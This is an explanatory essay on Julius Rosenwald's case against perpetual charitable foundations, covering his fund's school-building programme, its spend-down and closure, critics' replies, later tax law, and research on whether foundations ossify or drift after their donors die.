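# Julius Rosenwald's case against perpetual foundations, and what it says about value drift

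## Who was Julius Rosenwald, and how did his fund spend itself out of existence?

Julius Rosenwald (1862–1932) was an American businessman who ran Sears, Roebuck, the Chicago mail-order company, and gave away tens of millions of dollars. He helped build about five thousand schools for Black children in the rural South. He also became the best-known opponent of charitable funds meant to last forever. He ordered his own fund to spend all its money within 25 years of his death, and in 1929 he published an essay urging other rich people to do the same. The fund closed in 1948. His essay is relevant to a newer idea, patient philanthropy, which means investing charitable money for decades or centuries to give more, or more wisely, later.

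Rosenwald made men's suits, and Richard Sears was one of his best customers. In the mid-1890s, Rosenwald and his brother-in-law joined Sears's firm. Sears was a brilliant salesman, but his clerks threw order slips into laundry baskets and left them there for weeks. Rosenwald brought in a warehouse system that could handle up to 100,000 orders a day. In 1908, after the two men disagreed over whether to advertise their way out of a recession, Sears resigned and Rosenwald took control. Wooster (1998), in *Should Foundations Live Forever?*, puts Rosenwald's lifetime giving at $63 million. Wooster is sympathetic to Rosenwald, and says at the outset that he thinks no foundation should outlast its donor by more than 25 years.

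### Some terms

A foundation is an organisation that holds money for charitable purposes and usually gives it out in grants. John D. Rockefeller set up the Rockefeller Foundation in 1913 under a New York charter with no time limit, which makes it a perpetual foundation. An endowment is money given to be invested, like the $43 million that the University of Chicago held in the 1920s. The invested sum is the principal, and the money it earns is the income. Rosenwald called an endowment a perpetuity if its principal could never be spent. Andrew Carnegie created one when he gave $750,000 to Tuskegee Institute, the Black college in Alabama, on condition that it spend only the interest. Rosenwald objected, and Carnegie loosened the terms. In one of his own gifts, the news agency JTA reported, Rosenwald required the trustees to set aside 3 to 5 percent of the principal every year on top of the income,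 so that most of the endowment would be free for use within about 33 years.

Donor intent is what the giver wanted the money to do. Baron Maurice de Hirsch, for instance, founded a fund in 1891 to help Russian and Romanian immigrants to America. The dead hand is the control a dead donor's fixed instructions still have over the money. Bryan Mullanphy left money for travellers stranded in St. Louis on their way west. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Julius Rosenwald’s Crusade*, an extract from a biography by Rosenwald's grandson Peter Ascoli, describes thousands of dollars sitting in a vault after the railway came, because the law allowed no other use for them.

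Ossification is an institution's failure to change its purposes or habits when circumstances change. Rosenwald thought he saw this at the Rockefeller Foundation, where he sat on the board and feared a loss of imagination and enterprise. Value drift is an institution's gradual move away from its founder's aims. William Sutter, who ran a medical charity for a donor he had known well, told Wooster's readers that directors and trustees take up pet ideas of their own as the founder's lifetime recedes. Suppose a donor leaves money for village schools. The fund has ossified if its trustees are still building schools after the villages have emptied, and it has drifted if they are buying paintings instead. A spend-down foundation, which spends its principal as well as its income and closes by a set date, has less time to ossify or drift.

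### The schools

Rosenwald worked out his method of giving before he had a fund. In 1910 he offered $25,000 towards any YMCA building for Black residents once other donors had raised $75,000, and a dozen buildings followed, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *The Greatest 20th-Century Donor You've Never Heard Of*. A friend gave him *Up From Slavery*, the autobiography of Booker T. Washington, the head of Tuskegee. Rosenwald had already noticed a similarity between attacks on Jews in Europe and a 1908 race riot in Springfield, his home town, as Philanthropy Roundtable's *The Legacy of Julius Rosenwald* recounts. He met Washington in Chicago in May 1911, and the next year Washington asked him to help build small rural schools.

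The first six schools opened near Tuskegee around 1913–14. Rosenwald agreed to help with up to a hundred more, mostly in Alabama, and by the end of the decade there were 716 in eleven states. Washington died in 1915. Two years later Rosenwald created the Julius Rosenwald Fund, and for its first ten years his family ran it with no professional staff.

The Fund made matching grants, paying only where local people raised at least as much and the local authorities cooperated. In Boligee, Alabama, in 1916, after the boll weevil had ruined the cotton crop, field hands walked four miles through mud to a fund-raising meeting. An old man who had lived under slavery emptied his life's savings, $38, onto the table. White-run school boards habitually diverted money from Black schools. Aaronson and Mazumder (2009), in *The Impact of Rosenwald Schools on Black Achievement*, explain that the Fund therefore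 concentrated on well-lit buildings, desks and blackboards, which a board could not easily take away. It withheld the last payment from any building that fell short of its standards.

By 1932 the programme had produced 5,357 buildings. Wooster's figures for who paid come to $28.4 million:

| Source of money | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | $18.1 million | 64% |
| Black residents | $4.7 million | 17% |
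| Rosenwald and his Fund | $4.4 million | 15% |
| Other foundations (but see below) | $1.2 million | 4% |

Wooster calls all 5,357 buildings schools, but the Fund's records list 4,977 schools, and BlackPast's *Rosenwald Fund Schools (1912-1932)* correctly includes teachers' homes and workshops in the larger total. He also credits other foundations with the $1.2 million, but the Fund's index cards list only four kinds of payer: the Fund, governments, local Black residents and local white residents. The money therefore probably came from local white residents. Ascoli, in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Rosenwald Fund* (2007), puts Rosenwald's share of the cost at a quarter to a third. A quarter is about right for the earliest schools, but his range is too high for the programme as a whole, since the share was 10 to 15 percent in the last five years. Black residents paid slightly more than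 Rosenwald did, and their $4.7 million excludes the land, materials and labour they gave.

Aaronson and Mazumder, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, set out to measure what the pupils gained. They matched the index cards, which record the county and year of each building, to census samples from 1900 to 1930 and to the records of men who enlisted in the Second World War. For every county and year of birth they estimated how much room the new schools had:

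exposure = (45 × Rosenwald teachers) ÷ (rural Black children aged 7 to 17), averaged over the years in which a child was 7 to 13

The figure of 45 was the usual class size at the time. An exposure of 0 means no school places, and 1 means a place for every rural Black child in the county. Because the schools opened at different dates, children born a few years apart in the same county had different exposure, and the estimate comes from comparing them. The control groups were rural white children and urban Black children, whom the programme did not aim to serve.

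Full exposure to the new schools, compared with none, added about 1.2 years of schooling for rural Black men and made no meaningful difference to the control groups. But most counties had too few of the schools for all their rural Black children. Average exposure for Black men born in 1925 was 0.36, which implies a gain of a little under half a year. Within a generation, the schooling gap between Black and white men in the South shrank from about 3 years to 1.8, and the implied gain accounts for close to 40 percent of that narrowing.

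Aaronson and Mazumder checked whether villages willing to raise money for a school already cared more about education and would have pulled ahead anyway. They found no sign of this. The counties that built first had slightly lower Black attendance beforehand than the counties that never built. The effect on attendance also appeared when they compared the places in Alabama that got early schools, largely because Washington happened to live there, with counties just over the state line. They also looked for an effect on height, which schooling should not alter, and found none.

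Aaronson and Mazumder estimate that the whole investment, counting teachers' pay and the wages that pupils gave up, returned 7 to 9 percent a year after inflation, when government bonds yielded about 5 percent. This estimate matters most to someone deciding between giving now and investing to give later, but it is also their least certain, because they had to assume that each extra year of school raised earnings by 5 or 7 percent. In *Black Economic Progress in the Jim Crow South*, Mohammed and Mohnen (2025) looked at jobs directly and found that by 1940 the schools had brought more Black women into work and into better occupations, but they found little evidence of better occupations for Black men.

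### The letter of 1928

In 1927 Rosenwald asked a friend on the Rockefeller Foundation's board to find the best man available to help him use his money wisely. The friend suggested Edwin Embree, a vice-president of that foundation, who had grown up on the campus of a racially integrated college in Kentucky. Embree became the Fund's first and only president.

The enlarged board held its first formal meeting on 30 April 1928, and Rosenwald opened it by announcing a gift of Sears stock worth $2 million. Ascoli's biography gives the gift as 200,000 shares, but JTA reported at the time that it was 20,000, at a nominal $100 each. The gift raised the Fund's holding from 180,000 shares to 200,000. Its assets now came to about $20 million, which made it one of the ten largest foundations in the country.

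Rosenwald made the gift on the condition that the Fund spend everything, principal and interest, within 25 years of his death. He gave his reasons in a letter to the trustees. He had noticed that people in charge of large funds like to keep the principal whole and often want to add unspent income to it. He thought they would do more good by spending as opportunities turned up. He also believed that organisations that prolong their existence almost always slide into bureaucracy and "a formal or perfunctory attitude toward the work". He wrote, "Coming generations can be relied upon to provide for their own needs". He and Embree also decided that no trustee except the two of them could serve for more than six years in a row.

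In the letter, Rosenwald worries about ossification, with trustees holding on to the money, but he never mentions the risk that they might betray his wishes. JTA reported that he later said the board had been in "full and sympathetic accord" with him, though a board that included his son, his daughter and a son-in-law was perhaps unlikely to say otherwise.

### The crash and the rescue

Rosenwald had made his fortune at Sears, and the Fund kept most or all of its money in Sears stock. The stock fell from $190 before the crash of October 1929 to $10 in June 1932, and the Fund's assets fell from a peak of over $40 million to just under $3 million. Ascoli says that the Fund owned nothing but Sears stock, while Aaronson and Mazumder, following a 1934 account, say that the stock made up two-thirds of its assets. If the Fund still had its 200,000 shares, they were worth $38 million at $190 a share,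 which fits Ascoli's account better.

Meanwhile the pledges Rosenwald had made in good years were falling due. Embree reluctantly cut a few staff. Rosenwald wanted to go further and at one point suggested merging the Fund with two other foundations, which suggests he was not attached to the institution for its own sake. He died in January 1932, with the share price still falling, and Embree and Rosenwald's eldest son, Lessing, looked for help.

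Ascoli tells the story in The Chronicle of Philanthropy. One of the Carnegie foundations gave $200,000 for school libraries and other projects. The Rockefeller lawyers said a loan was impossible, then devised a complicated arrangement that amounted to a covert loan. Under this arrangement, the General Education Board, a Rockefeller foundation for schooling, paid the Fund more than $250,000, part of which the Fund had to return. Together, the two sums came to about 15 percent of what the Fund had left. The Fund survived because of this money and a recovery in Sears stock after June 1932.

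The rescue counts against Rosenwald's argument, because the foundations that provided it had no closing date and had money to spare in 1932 because their trustees had conserved it, a habit he deplored. The crash is weaker evidence against him, since a perpetual foundation with everything in Sears stock would have lost just as much of its value. Faster spending would have helped, because any shares the trustees sold before October 1929 would have fetched far more than the ones they kept. Rosenwald had told reporters in 1928 that the trustees might give away the whole fund within five years.

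### A change of purpose?

By then the Fund had moved well beyond school buildings. At his first board meeting Embree proposed fellowships for gifted Black Americans, and Rosenwald "enthusiastically approved", Stephanie Deutsch writes in *Rosenwald’s Shadow*, a review of a biography of Embree for Philanthropy Roundtable. The awards were about $1,000 each. W. E. B. Du Bois, Langston Hughes and Zora Neale Hurston all held one, and Ralph Ellison wrote *Invisible Man* on his. The letters of 1928–1931 in Fisk University's *Correspondence on Julius Rosenwald Fund Initiatives* cover hospitals, health programmes and motion pictures. Rosenwald's interest in cheaper medical care for the middle class led a branch of the Chicago Medical Society to denounce a drift towards socialised medicine, JTA reported.

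The Fund changed more sharply after the crash. It stopped building schools in 1932, and Embree gave up large grants to universities and tried to make the Fund a source of ideas more than of money. The Fund ran the programme described in *The Rural School Project of the Rosenwald Fund, 1934-1946* (Ryckeley, 2015), and helped pay for the airfield at Tuskegee where more than 900 Black pilots trained for the war.

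Deutsch complains that Embree's biographer never asks whether Rosenwald would have wanted this. The Fund kept to its stated purpose, but that proves little, because the "welfare of mankind" rules out almost nothing. Rosenwald had also said in 1928 that, beyond the money for Black schools and colleges, the Fund's officers could do as they wished so long as they spent the money in time. His conduct is better evidence of what he wanted. He backed the fellowships, and the move into medicine began while he was alive and could have stopped it. Nobody can know what he would have thought of the choices made after 1932, although at Sears he had made a practice of trusting able subordinates. The Fund changed its programmes a great deal but stayed close to its main cause, the prospects of Black Americans, which looks more like adaptation than value drift. It was not a severe test, however, because the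 man Rosenwald had picked ran the Fund to the end.

### The closure

Embree closed the Fund in 1948, sixteen years after Rosenwald's death and nine before the deadline. (Wooster's "fifteen years" and "full decade" are both slightly off.) Ascoli attributes the early closing to damage from the Depression, so both principle and a shortage of money contributed to it. The Fund almost certainly did not give away the $70 million that popular accounts sometimes credit it with. It had $20 million in 1928, was worth twice that only briefly and on paper, and then lost nearly all of it. Totals of that size cover all of Rosenwald's giving, both personal and through the Fund, which Wooster puts at $63 million.

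The Fund's own history, *Investment in people* (Embree and Waxman, 1949), appeared the next year. In a passage that Wooster quotes, it reports that the trustees and officers ended "more than ever convinced" of Rosenwald's wisdom. They felt that the Fund had done more in a short life than it could have done as a perpetual endowment, because nobody was preoccupied with saving capital and nobody had time to grow stale. Embree was judging his own twenty years as president, and Julia Waxman had compiled a reading list on race relations that the Fund published in 1945, according to The Online Books Page's *More about Julius Rosenwald Fund*. Because they knew the work from the inside, their account of how it felt to run a foundation with a deadline deserves some weight, but they had no more evidence than anyone else about whether a perpetual Rosenwald Fund would have done worse.

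## What did "Principles of Public Giving" argue, and how did critics answer?

Rosenwald made his case publicly in three magazine articles, beginning almost twenty years before his Fund closed. The publicity over his 1928 gift had brought him invitations to write. "The Burden of Wealth", which he dictated as an interview, appeared in the Saturday Evening Post, a mass-market weekly, on 5 January 1929. "Principles of Public Giving" followed in the May issue of the Atlantic Monthly, which had a smaller and more bookish readership. A sequel, "The Trend Away from Perpetuities", appeared there in December 1930. Ascoli, in the extract that Philanthropy Roundtable published, thinks the Post article is in many ways the clearer of the first two. The Atlantic essay gave more examples and stated the conclusion more bluntly.

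According to Thelin and Trollinger's *Forever is a Long Time* (2010), the economist Turgot had already attacked perpetual endowments in eighteenth-century France because he thought they drained both the economy and the energy of the people who ran them. In 1909, Rosenwald warned Chicago's Jewish charities about organizations that had outlived their usefulness. Before he committed his own money, he had experts investigate the record of endowments, and he called their findings "discouraging in the extreme", according to extracts from the Post article in JTA's *J. D. B. News Letter* (1929). He did not object to foundations in general, only to perpetual endowments.

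Rosenwald's argument, pieced together from his two 1929 articles, is roughly that nobody can foresee what people will need in the distant future, so a gift with a fixed purpose will eventually serve a need that no longer exists. A gift without a fixed purpose avoids this problem. But if its trustees may spend only the income, they will come to care more about keeping the money than using it, and a bureaucracy will grow up around it. Meanwhile, people who need help today go without. Their sacrifice achieves nothing, because later generations will have their own money and know their own needs better. Donors should therefore let trustees spend the principal, and preferably require them to spend all of it within a generation.

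Rosenwald also opposed perpetual foundations for two reasons that were more about fairness than efficiency. He thought the generation that helped to make a millionaire should be the one to benefit from his giving, and he disliked the thought of 1920s fortunes influencing the nation's affairs "five hundred or a thousand years hence".

### Purposes that go out of date

The Atlantic essay opens with charities that no longer made sense. Rosenwald's examples included a fund that gave students at an Oxford college half a loaf of bread a day, Mullanphy's money for stranded westward travellers, and Benjamin Franklin's loan funds for young craftsmen. The largest was Sailors' Snug Harbor, a home for retired sailors. Robert Richard Randall, a late eighteenth-century American, left his Manhattan farm to support it. By 1929 the land was worth more than $30 million, which Rosenwald, as quoted by Wooster,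 said was far more than old sailors could reasonably need.

Unlike Mullanphy's fund, which ran out of stranded travellers to help, Snug Harbor still had old sailors to serve. Randall's trustees used the rents to build a home on Staten Island that housed 1,000 of them by the end of the nineteenth century, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Serving Elderly Sailors in America’s First Secular Charity*. They moved the home to North Carolina in 1976, and the endowment still helps elderly people who spent at least ten years at sea. The charity had more money than its purpose required, and widening that purpose would have solved the problem just as well as setting a closing date.

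The law already offered some relief. Under the doctrine of cy pres (French for "as near as possible"), a court can rewrite the terms of a charitable trust whose purpose has become impossible, but Brody explains in *Charitable Endowments and the Democratization of Dynasty* that courts usually change as little as they can. Rosenwald wanted legislators to loosen the law and donors to stop creating such trusts. The problem continued after his death. At the University of California, San Diego, a scholarship for Jewish orphans who wanted a graduate degree in aeronautical engineering went ten years without a qualified applicant, and the fund grew to $400,000. Thelin and Trollinger add that many colleges never ask a court to change such terms.

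A donor can also use the original deed to plan for change. Baron de Hirsch specified in his deed where the money should go if emigration from Russia and Romania dwindled. After the United States restricted immigration in 1924, Rosenwald, a trustee of the fund, proposed helping Russian and Romanian settlers in Palestine, and his fellow trustees agreed. This suggests that obsolescence is a good argument for flexible purposes but a much weaker one for closing foundations. George Vincent, the president of the Rockefeller Foundation, may have seen this when he wrote to Rosenwald that experience had proved the case against "specific permanent endowments". The phrase excluded his own foundation, whose purpose was very broad.

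In 1962 the historian Daniel Boorstin observed that Rosenwald had attacked charities with overly narrow purposes, whereas the foundations that had since come to dominate American giving had very general ones. Boorstin thought this made them more dangerous, because they would never become obsolete and so would never have a reason to stop. In his view, they were large, independent and self-perpetuating, and were tempted to launch spectacular projects of their own instead of encouraging efforts already under way in the community.

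Boorstin was right that Rosenwald's examples of the bread and the covered wagons are weak evidence about a foundation that may do anything. But this weakened only one of Rosenwald's premises, and Boorstin accepted the conclusion, praising Rosenwald for insisting that a healthy foundation tends to close itself down. Rosenwald's charge that trustees hoard money applies even to a foundation with the broadest possible purpose, and he set a deadline for his own Fund although its purpose was that broad.

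### Trustees who will not spend

Rosenwald had seen trustees hoard money while serving on the University of Chicago's board. The other trustees were reluctant to spend the principal of its $43 million endowment, even on books or professors' research. He thought that as trustees of perpetual endowments grew old, they would inevitably become more concerned with conserving the funds than with getting the most use out of them.

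Timidity only partly explains this. Some of the university's principal could not be spent until Rosenwald persuaded John D. Rockefeller to relax the terms of his gifts. Rosenwald would have replied that trustees seldom ask donors for such changes, although Carnegie had agreed to loosen the terms of his Tuskegee gift when asked.

Rosenwald thought that permanence led to bureaucracy in much the same way. Henry Pritchett, the president of the Carnegie Foundation for the Advancement of Teaching, answered him in the Atlantic later in 1929. Pritchett argued that any lasting organisation may decay and tends to put its own machinery above its purpose, so the same reasoning would justify closing universities and governments too. Ascoli counts Pritchett among the people who wrote to Rosenwald approvingly, so Pritchett may have been more polite in private, or agreed with part of the case.

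Rosenwald had left himself open to this objection, because his 1928 letter spoke generally of organisations that prolong their existence. The best reply is that other institutions have to keep somebody's support. A government faces voters, and a university has to attract students and new gifts, but a foundation that lives on its investments needs nobody's approval. Rosenwald also didn't want the University of Chicago to close. He wanted it to use its money and then make its case to new donors. "Real endowments are not money, but ideas," he wrote in the 1930 sequel, and he expected useful ideas to find support for as long as they deserved it. Pritchett's objection refutes the claim that permanence always corrupts, but it doesn't answer the narrower worry about permanent bodies that answer to no one.

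### What he proposed

"I am opposed to gifts in perpetuity for any purpose," Rosenwald wrote in the Atlantic, but he added that he was not recommending reckless spending of principal. He favoured gifts that let trustees spend the income and, when they saw a good use for more money, up to perhaps "5 or 10 percent" of the principal each year.

The 5 to 10 percent is therefore a ceiling, and trustees who chose to spend no principal could keep the fund going forever. If Rosenwald meant a percentage of the original gift, trustees who always spent the maximum would exhaust the fund in 10 to 20 years. If he meant a percentage of whatever remained, the money would never quite run out. Assuming the trustees spent all the income and the investments kept their value, 28 percent of the principal would be left after 25 years at the 5 percent rate, and 7 percent at the 10 percent rate.

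Elsewhere in the essay, Rosenwald prescribed a much stronger remedy, which was to make funds spend all their money within a generation. He called this "a radical operation" for the disease of bureaucracy. He also printed the letter that imposed a deadline on his own Fund.

Permission to spend principal helps trustees who want to spend it, but does nothing about trustees who would rather save, and Rosenwald believed that trustees inevitably end up wanting to save. Other donors of the 1920s had given such permission. Simon Guggenheim allowed his foundation's trustees to spend principal in an emergency, though he hoped they never would. The department-store owner Edward Filene gave the trustees of his Twentieth Century Fund full power to spend principal from 1947. The Commonwealth Fund and the Sloan Foundation had similar clauses. The trustees, perhaps for good reasons, chose not to run these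 endowments down, and all four foundations still existed when Wooster wrote in 1998. But if Rosenwald was right about trustees, only a deadline or a compulsory rate of spending, like the one he attached to some of his own gifts, would have achieved what he wanted.

Pritchett also objected to deadlines. He predicted that trustees with a time limit would make small grants for years, still have most of the money as the date approached, and then have to give it away in enormous sums, a process in which he saw "no wisdom."

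The foundation of Maurice Falk, a Pittsburgh metals manufacturer who admired Rosenwald, offers a partial test. Falk's deed encouraged his trustees to spend only income for the first 15 years, then required them to start distributing principal and finish within 35 years of the founding. The trustees needed an extra year, which a court granted, and the foundation closed in December 1965. This mildly supports Pritchett, though Falk's timetable contributed to the problem by holding back the principal for so long. Requiring trustees to spend a set share of the principal every year avoids most of this problem. The Rosenwald Fund provides little evidence here, because the crash had already wiped out most of the money that its trustees might have had to spend in a hurry at the end.

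### Will later generations provide?

Rosenwald was confident that the people of the future would be as humane, able and energetic as his own contemporaries. He had some grounds for this, since by his account gifts to public welfare in the United States had totaled $2.5 billion in a recent 15-year period, as much as the whole country had been worth a century earlier. A. Lawrence Lowell, the president of Harvard, wrote to say he was less certain that later generations would be as generous.

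The $2.5 billion is only a partial answer to Lowell. It suggests that later generations will be able to give more, but Lowell doubted whether they would be willing. Thelin and Trollinger side with Rosenwald. They expect economic growth and charitable giving to continue, and conclude that today's gifts should meet today's needs.

Even if they are right about the total, some causes may still go without. The pupils of Rosenwald's schools, for example, could not rely on the generosity of the white officials who governed them, and there may well be groups in the same position a century from now. On the other hand, a living donor noticed those children and acted on the advice of a contemporary, Booker T. Washington, which a trustee carrying out instructions from 1810 would probably not have done.

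Bernhard Osterlonk, another of Rosenwald's correspondents, disputed none of the essay's premises but feared that good reasoning would do little to change many donors' behaviour. These donors, he wrote, give to build "a monument to their philanthropy", and the main attraction is an endowment that carries their name forever.

Most of the letters Rosenwald received agreed with him. Robert Brookings, the founder of the Brookings Institution, told him that his gifts were insignificant compared with the value of this idea. Several donors, including Brookings, Filene and George Eastman of Kodak, made the terms of their gifts more flexible, but the Brookings Institution and the Twentieth Century Fund carried on. In his 1930 article, Rosenwald cited the friendly letters as evidence of a trend. Ascoli, Rosenwald's grandson, calls that article self-serving and concludes that the crusade had little real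 impact. Still, donors who want a monument don't need a perpetual foundation, since people still call the buildings Rosenwald schools decades after the Fund closed.

### Congress takes up the argument

In the 1950s and 1960s, members of Congress tried to turn Rosenwald's advice to donors into law, often for reasons he did not share. In 1954 a House committee under B. Carroll Reece, a Tennessee Republican who was looking for Communist influence in foundations, recommended that almost all of them should close within 25 years. The committee's fear that foundations calcify was close to Rosenwald's reasoning, but it also worried that a foundation might fall into the hands of people whose aims differed materially from its creator's. The press mocked the report, and nothing came of it.

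Wright Patman, a populist Democrat from Texas, had more success. He began investigating foundations in 1961 and considered them a huge, barely regulated economic power. He quoted Rosenwald in support and accused foundations of "hoarding rather than giving". Patman asked the Treasury for suggestions, but it opposed a time limit on foundations. It was concerned that donors had too much control and proposed that after 25 years a donor and his business associates should no longer make up a majority of the trustees.

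In the 1969 debate on tax reform, Patman and Senator Albert Gore Sr. proposed limiting new foundations to 25 years after the donor's death, which was Rosenwald's figure. A 40-year limit, under which existing foundations could have continued until 2009, reached the Senate. Foundations lobbied hard against it, and the Tax Reform Act of 1969 contained no such limit.

The Act did require foundations to pay out a minimum share of their assets each year, at first 6 percent and later 5. Under the previous rule, Brody notes, a foundation could lose its tax exemption if it unreasonably accumulated income. The new rule made hoarding harder but left perpetuity possible, as some simple arithmetic shows:

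yearly growth of the fund ≈ return on investments after inflation − 5 percent

A foundation that earns 5 percent a year after inflation and pays out the 5 percent minimum stays the same size indefinitely. If it earns 7 percent, it doubles in about 35 years, and if it earns 3 percent, it halves in about the same time. Rosenwald would have let trustees spend 5 to 10 percent of the principal each year in addition to the income, or 10 to 15 percent in total if investments earned 5 percent.

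A commission set up by John D. Rockefeller III defended the compromise, arguing that a payout rule makes a foundation earn its right to exist forever. This is a weak answer to Rosenwald, since a foundation can meet the rule by investing well, even if its grants have become outdated.

The rule also left out universities, where Rosenwald had found his main example of hoarding. In 2007 Senator Charles Grassley complained that Harvard was spending less than 5 percent of its endowment a year, and threatened universities with a similar requirement. Harvard and a few other rich universities held off legislation by promising to drop loans from their student aid. Harvard's endowment then fell by $10.1 billion, or 27 percent, in the recession. Thelin and Trollinger find it odd that universities, which had defended their saving as a cushion for bad times, could accept a loss on that scale but not a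 higher rate of spending.

### From trusting trustees to guarding founders

Rosenwald's own words give little support to the most influential reading of him today, which presents him as a defender of donor intent. In the passages that Ascoli, Wooster and JTA quote from his articles, he never complains that trustees betray donors. He comes closest in the Post article, where he calls mismanagement by administrators "by no means unimportant", but he ranks it below the fact that conditions change so fast that a good project may become useless or even harmful. He criticised trustees for being too cautious and too shy to ask donors to relax old rules. He thought donors who tied up their gifts were insulting their trustees, and he said one advantage of limiting a foundation's life was that it meant "placing confidence in living trustees".

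JTA's *Warburg and Percy Straus Advocate Elasticity in Welfare Foundations* (1929) reports how leading philanthropists responded to the Post article that January. Felix Warburg agreed with Rosenwald and added a different motive for giving during one's lifetime, which was to make sure "that the intentions are followed out as planned". Percy Straus, a fund-raiser for New York University, supported endowments with no fixed purpose, which addressed Rosenwald's worry about obsolescence but not his objection to permanent principal.

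Protecting the founder's wishes later became a common reason for closing a foundation. Lucille Markey gave her medical charity a 15-year life so that three trusted associates could spend the money. She did not want people she had never known giving it to causes she might have disliked. John M. Olin, who funded conservative and libertarian causes, also chose to have his foundation close. Its president, James Piereson, wrote in 2002 that Rosenwald had greatly influenced him. According to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Julius Rosenwald’s Timeless Legacy of Donor Intent*, Olin wanted trustees who had known him to carry out his wishes, and he wanted to concentrate his giving in a short period for greater effect.

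Olin's wish for concentrated giving is close to Rosenwald's thinking, but it is less clear that Rosenwald shared his wish for trustees who knew him. Philanthropy Roundtable says both men understood that later trustees might not carry out their wishes. Rosenwald may have thought so, and he did put members of his family on the board. But the freedom he gave the Fund's officers in 1928 would be strange if he was worried about disobedience.

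Both arguments support a closing date, but they lead to different kinds of foundation. A donor persuaded by Rosenwald would keep the purpose broad and leave the choices to the trustees, while a donor who fears betrayal has reason to write detailed instructions, like those that left Mullanphy's money in a vault. The fear of betrayal also doesn't always lead to a deadline. In a 1996 debate that Wooster describes, Heather Higgins, the president of the Randolph Foundation, argued for limited lives partly because a founder's friends and relatives die and are replaced by professionals with little interest in the donor. Michael Joyce, who ran the Bradley Foundation, shared her concern for founders but preferred to keep foundations going. He advised donors to state their wishes as explicitly as possible, and cited the Catholic Church as an institution that had stayed true to its founders' intentions.

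Closing dates have become much more common. Among the largest American foundations, those with an end date held 5 percent of the assets in the 1960s and 24 percent by 2010, according to a study by the consultancy Bridgespan cited in AEI's *Philanthropists Discover the Value of Sunsetting*. Philanthropy Roundtable reports a later survey of about 150 foundations in five countries, in which nearly half of those formed in the 2010s had a limited life. Ascoli may therefore have concluded too early that the crusade achieved little, although some of these donors probably had Olin's reasons rather than Rosenwald's.

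## Do foundations that outlive their founders ossify or drift?

Critics of perpetual foundations say that after the founder dies, trustees keep serving purposes nobody needs any more, save money they should be spending, and stop doing what the founder wanted. These three claims need separate tests, because any one of them can be true of a foundation without the others.

To test for obsolete purposes, a researcher would have to look at every foundation created in some period, including obscure ones, and judge whether anyone still needs what it pays for. Hoarding is easier to test because American foundations report their spending to the tax authorities every year. Drift is harder to test because the researcher needs a record of what the founder wanted, and many founders left only a line or two in a charter.

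### What changes when the last donor dies

The best evidence on hoarding comes from Brian Galle, a law professor at Georgetown University. Old foundations differ from young ones in size, staffing and mission, so comparing them proves little. In *The Quick (Spending) and the Dead*, Galle (2021) instead looked at what happened when a foundation's last living donor died. Donors die at fairly random times, and a foundation's mission and staff rarely change overnight. If its spending changes soon after the death, the most likely reason is that the donor is no longer watching.

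Galle used the Foundation Directory because public tax returns leave out donors' names. This reference work, published about every three years since the early 1960s, lists each foundation's donors and whether they are alive. It includes only the larger foundations, which hold more than 80 percent of the sector's assets. The economist Benjamin Marx had scanned the editions up to 1992, and he, Galle and a third colleague added the 1998 edition. For more financial detail, Galle matched the Directory's entries to tax returns from 1987 to 2012.

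He measured departures from donors' preferences in two ways:

overhead ratio = spending on anything other than grants ÷ total spending

payout rate = grants ÷ assets

Earlier research had found that donors dislike overhead. Galle reasoned that managers have selfish reasons to prefer high overhead, which pays for salaries and offices, and low payout, which keeps their jobs safe. He compared each foundation when it had one living donor with the same foundation when it had none, and adjusted for its age, the year and trends in its state.

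| Measure | Average | Change after the last donor's death | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overhead ratio | 16.5% of spending | up 12%, or 2 percentage points | 3.8% to 20.8% |
| Payout rate | 9.1% of assets | down 7%, or 0.6 percentage points | 1.7% to 12.1% |

At these averages, a foundation with $100 million would cut its grants from $9.1 million a year to about $8.5 million. Rosenwald was right about the direction of the change, but the immediate effect is modest.

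The overhead result is more robust than the payout result. Spending on things other than grants rose by about 14 percent, so the ratio did not go up merely because grants fell. In the smaller sample that Galle could match to tax returns, overhead rose by 23 percent, but the effect on payout was no longer statistically significant, with only about 5,000 usable records. Payout kept falling towards the legal minimum of 5 percent in later years, though Galle does not claim to have shown that the donor's death caused this longer decline.

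Overhead might rise because the foundation had to pay people to replace donors who had worked for free. Galle found no detectable change when a foundation went from two living donors to one, which would also mean losing a volunteer, but this estimate was too imprecise to rule out a substantial effect. Stronger evidence against this explanation is that overhead rose even at foundations that already paid their officers.

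A bequest from the donor might explain some of the fall in payout, because it increases the foundation's assets at once, while grants may take a few years to catch up. Galle adjusted for assets in his estimates of overhead but could not do so for payout, because assets are already part of that ratio. A bequest would explain a temporary dip better than a continuing decline towards 5 percent.

The law also encourages saving. About fifteen states presume that managers are imprudent if they spend more than 7 percent of an endowment in a year, and Galle (*Pay It Forward?*, 2016) found that such laws slowed foundations' spending. Most of these laws date from after 2006, too late to explain what happened at the Directory's foundations, but some of today's apparent hoarding may be caution about the law.

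Galle's design cannot show value drift, because neither of his measures tracks what grants were for. A foundation could keep its overhead low, spend quickly and still fund causes its founder detested. Galle suspects that managers who ignore donors on matters as visible as overhead ignore them even more when they choose causes, but higher overhead may also pay for useful expertise.

### How purposes change

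There is less systematic evidence about obsolete purposes. Mintz and Hagle, in *Perpetuity or Bust*, cite a 2020 study by Milway and Galligan of the governing documents of the 50 largest American private foundations. The study found that boards had more room to change course than they perhaps realised, and that many had amended the founding intentions. For the largest foundations at least, this supports Boorstin's point that broad purposes do not become obsolete, but it does not show how well trustees use their freedom.

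Purposes can also change without amendment. Horwitz (2023), in *Use of Restricted Assets During a Crisis*, points out that words like "education" and "health" change meaning from one generation to the next. Once the donor is dead, nobody is likely to complain about a small change in a charity's activities, and many small changes can add up to a new purpose. This gradual change keeps a foundation from ossifying, but it also lets the foundation drift.

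### The Ford Foundation

Edsel Ford, the son of the carmaker Henry Ford, set up the Ford Foundation in Michigan in 1936 with $25,000. Its charter allowed it to spend money on scientific, educational and charitable purposes, "all for the public welfare". Henry Ford objected to the idea of foundations, as Heather Higgins notes in Philanthropy Roundtable's *Should Foundations Exist in Perpetuity?*, but tax law made a foundation the best way to pass on his estate and keep the company in the family. At first the foundation mostly supported local institutions such as the Henry Ford Hospital. Edsel died in 1943 and Henry in 1947, and their bequests of company shares made the foundation the richest in the world.

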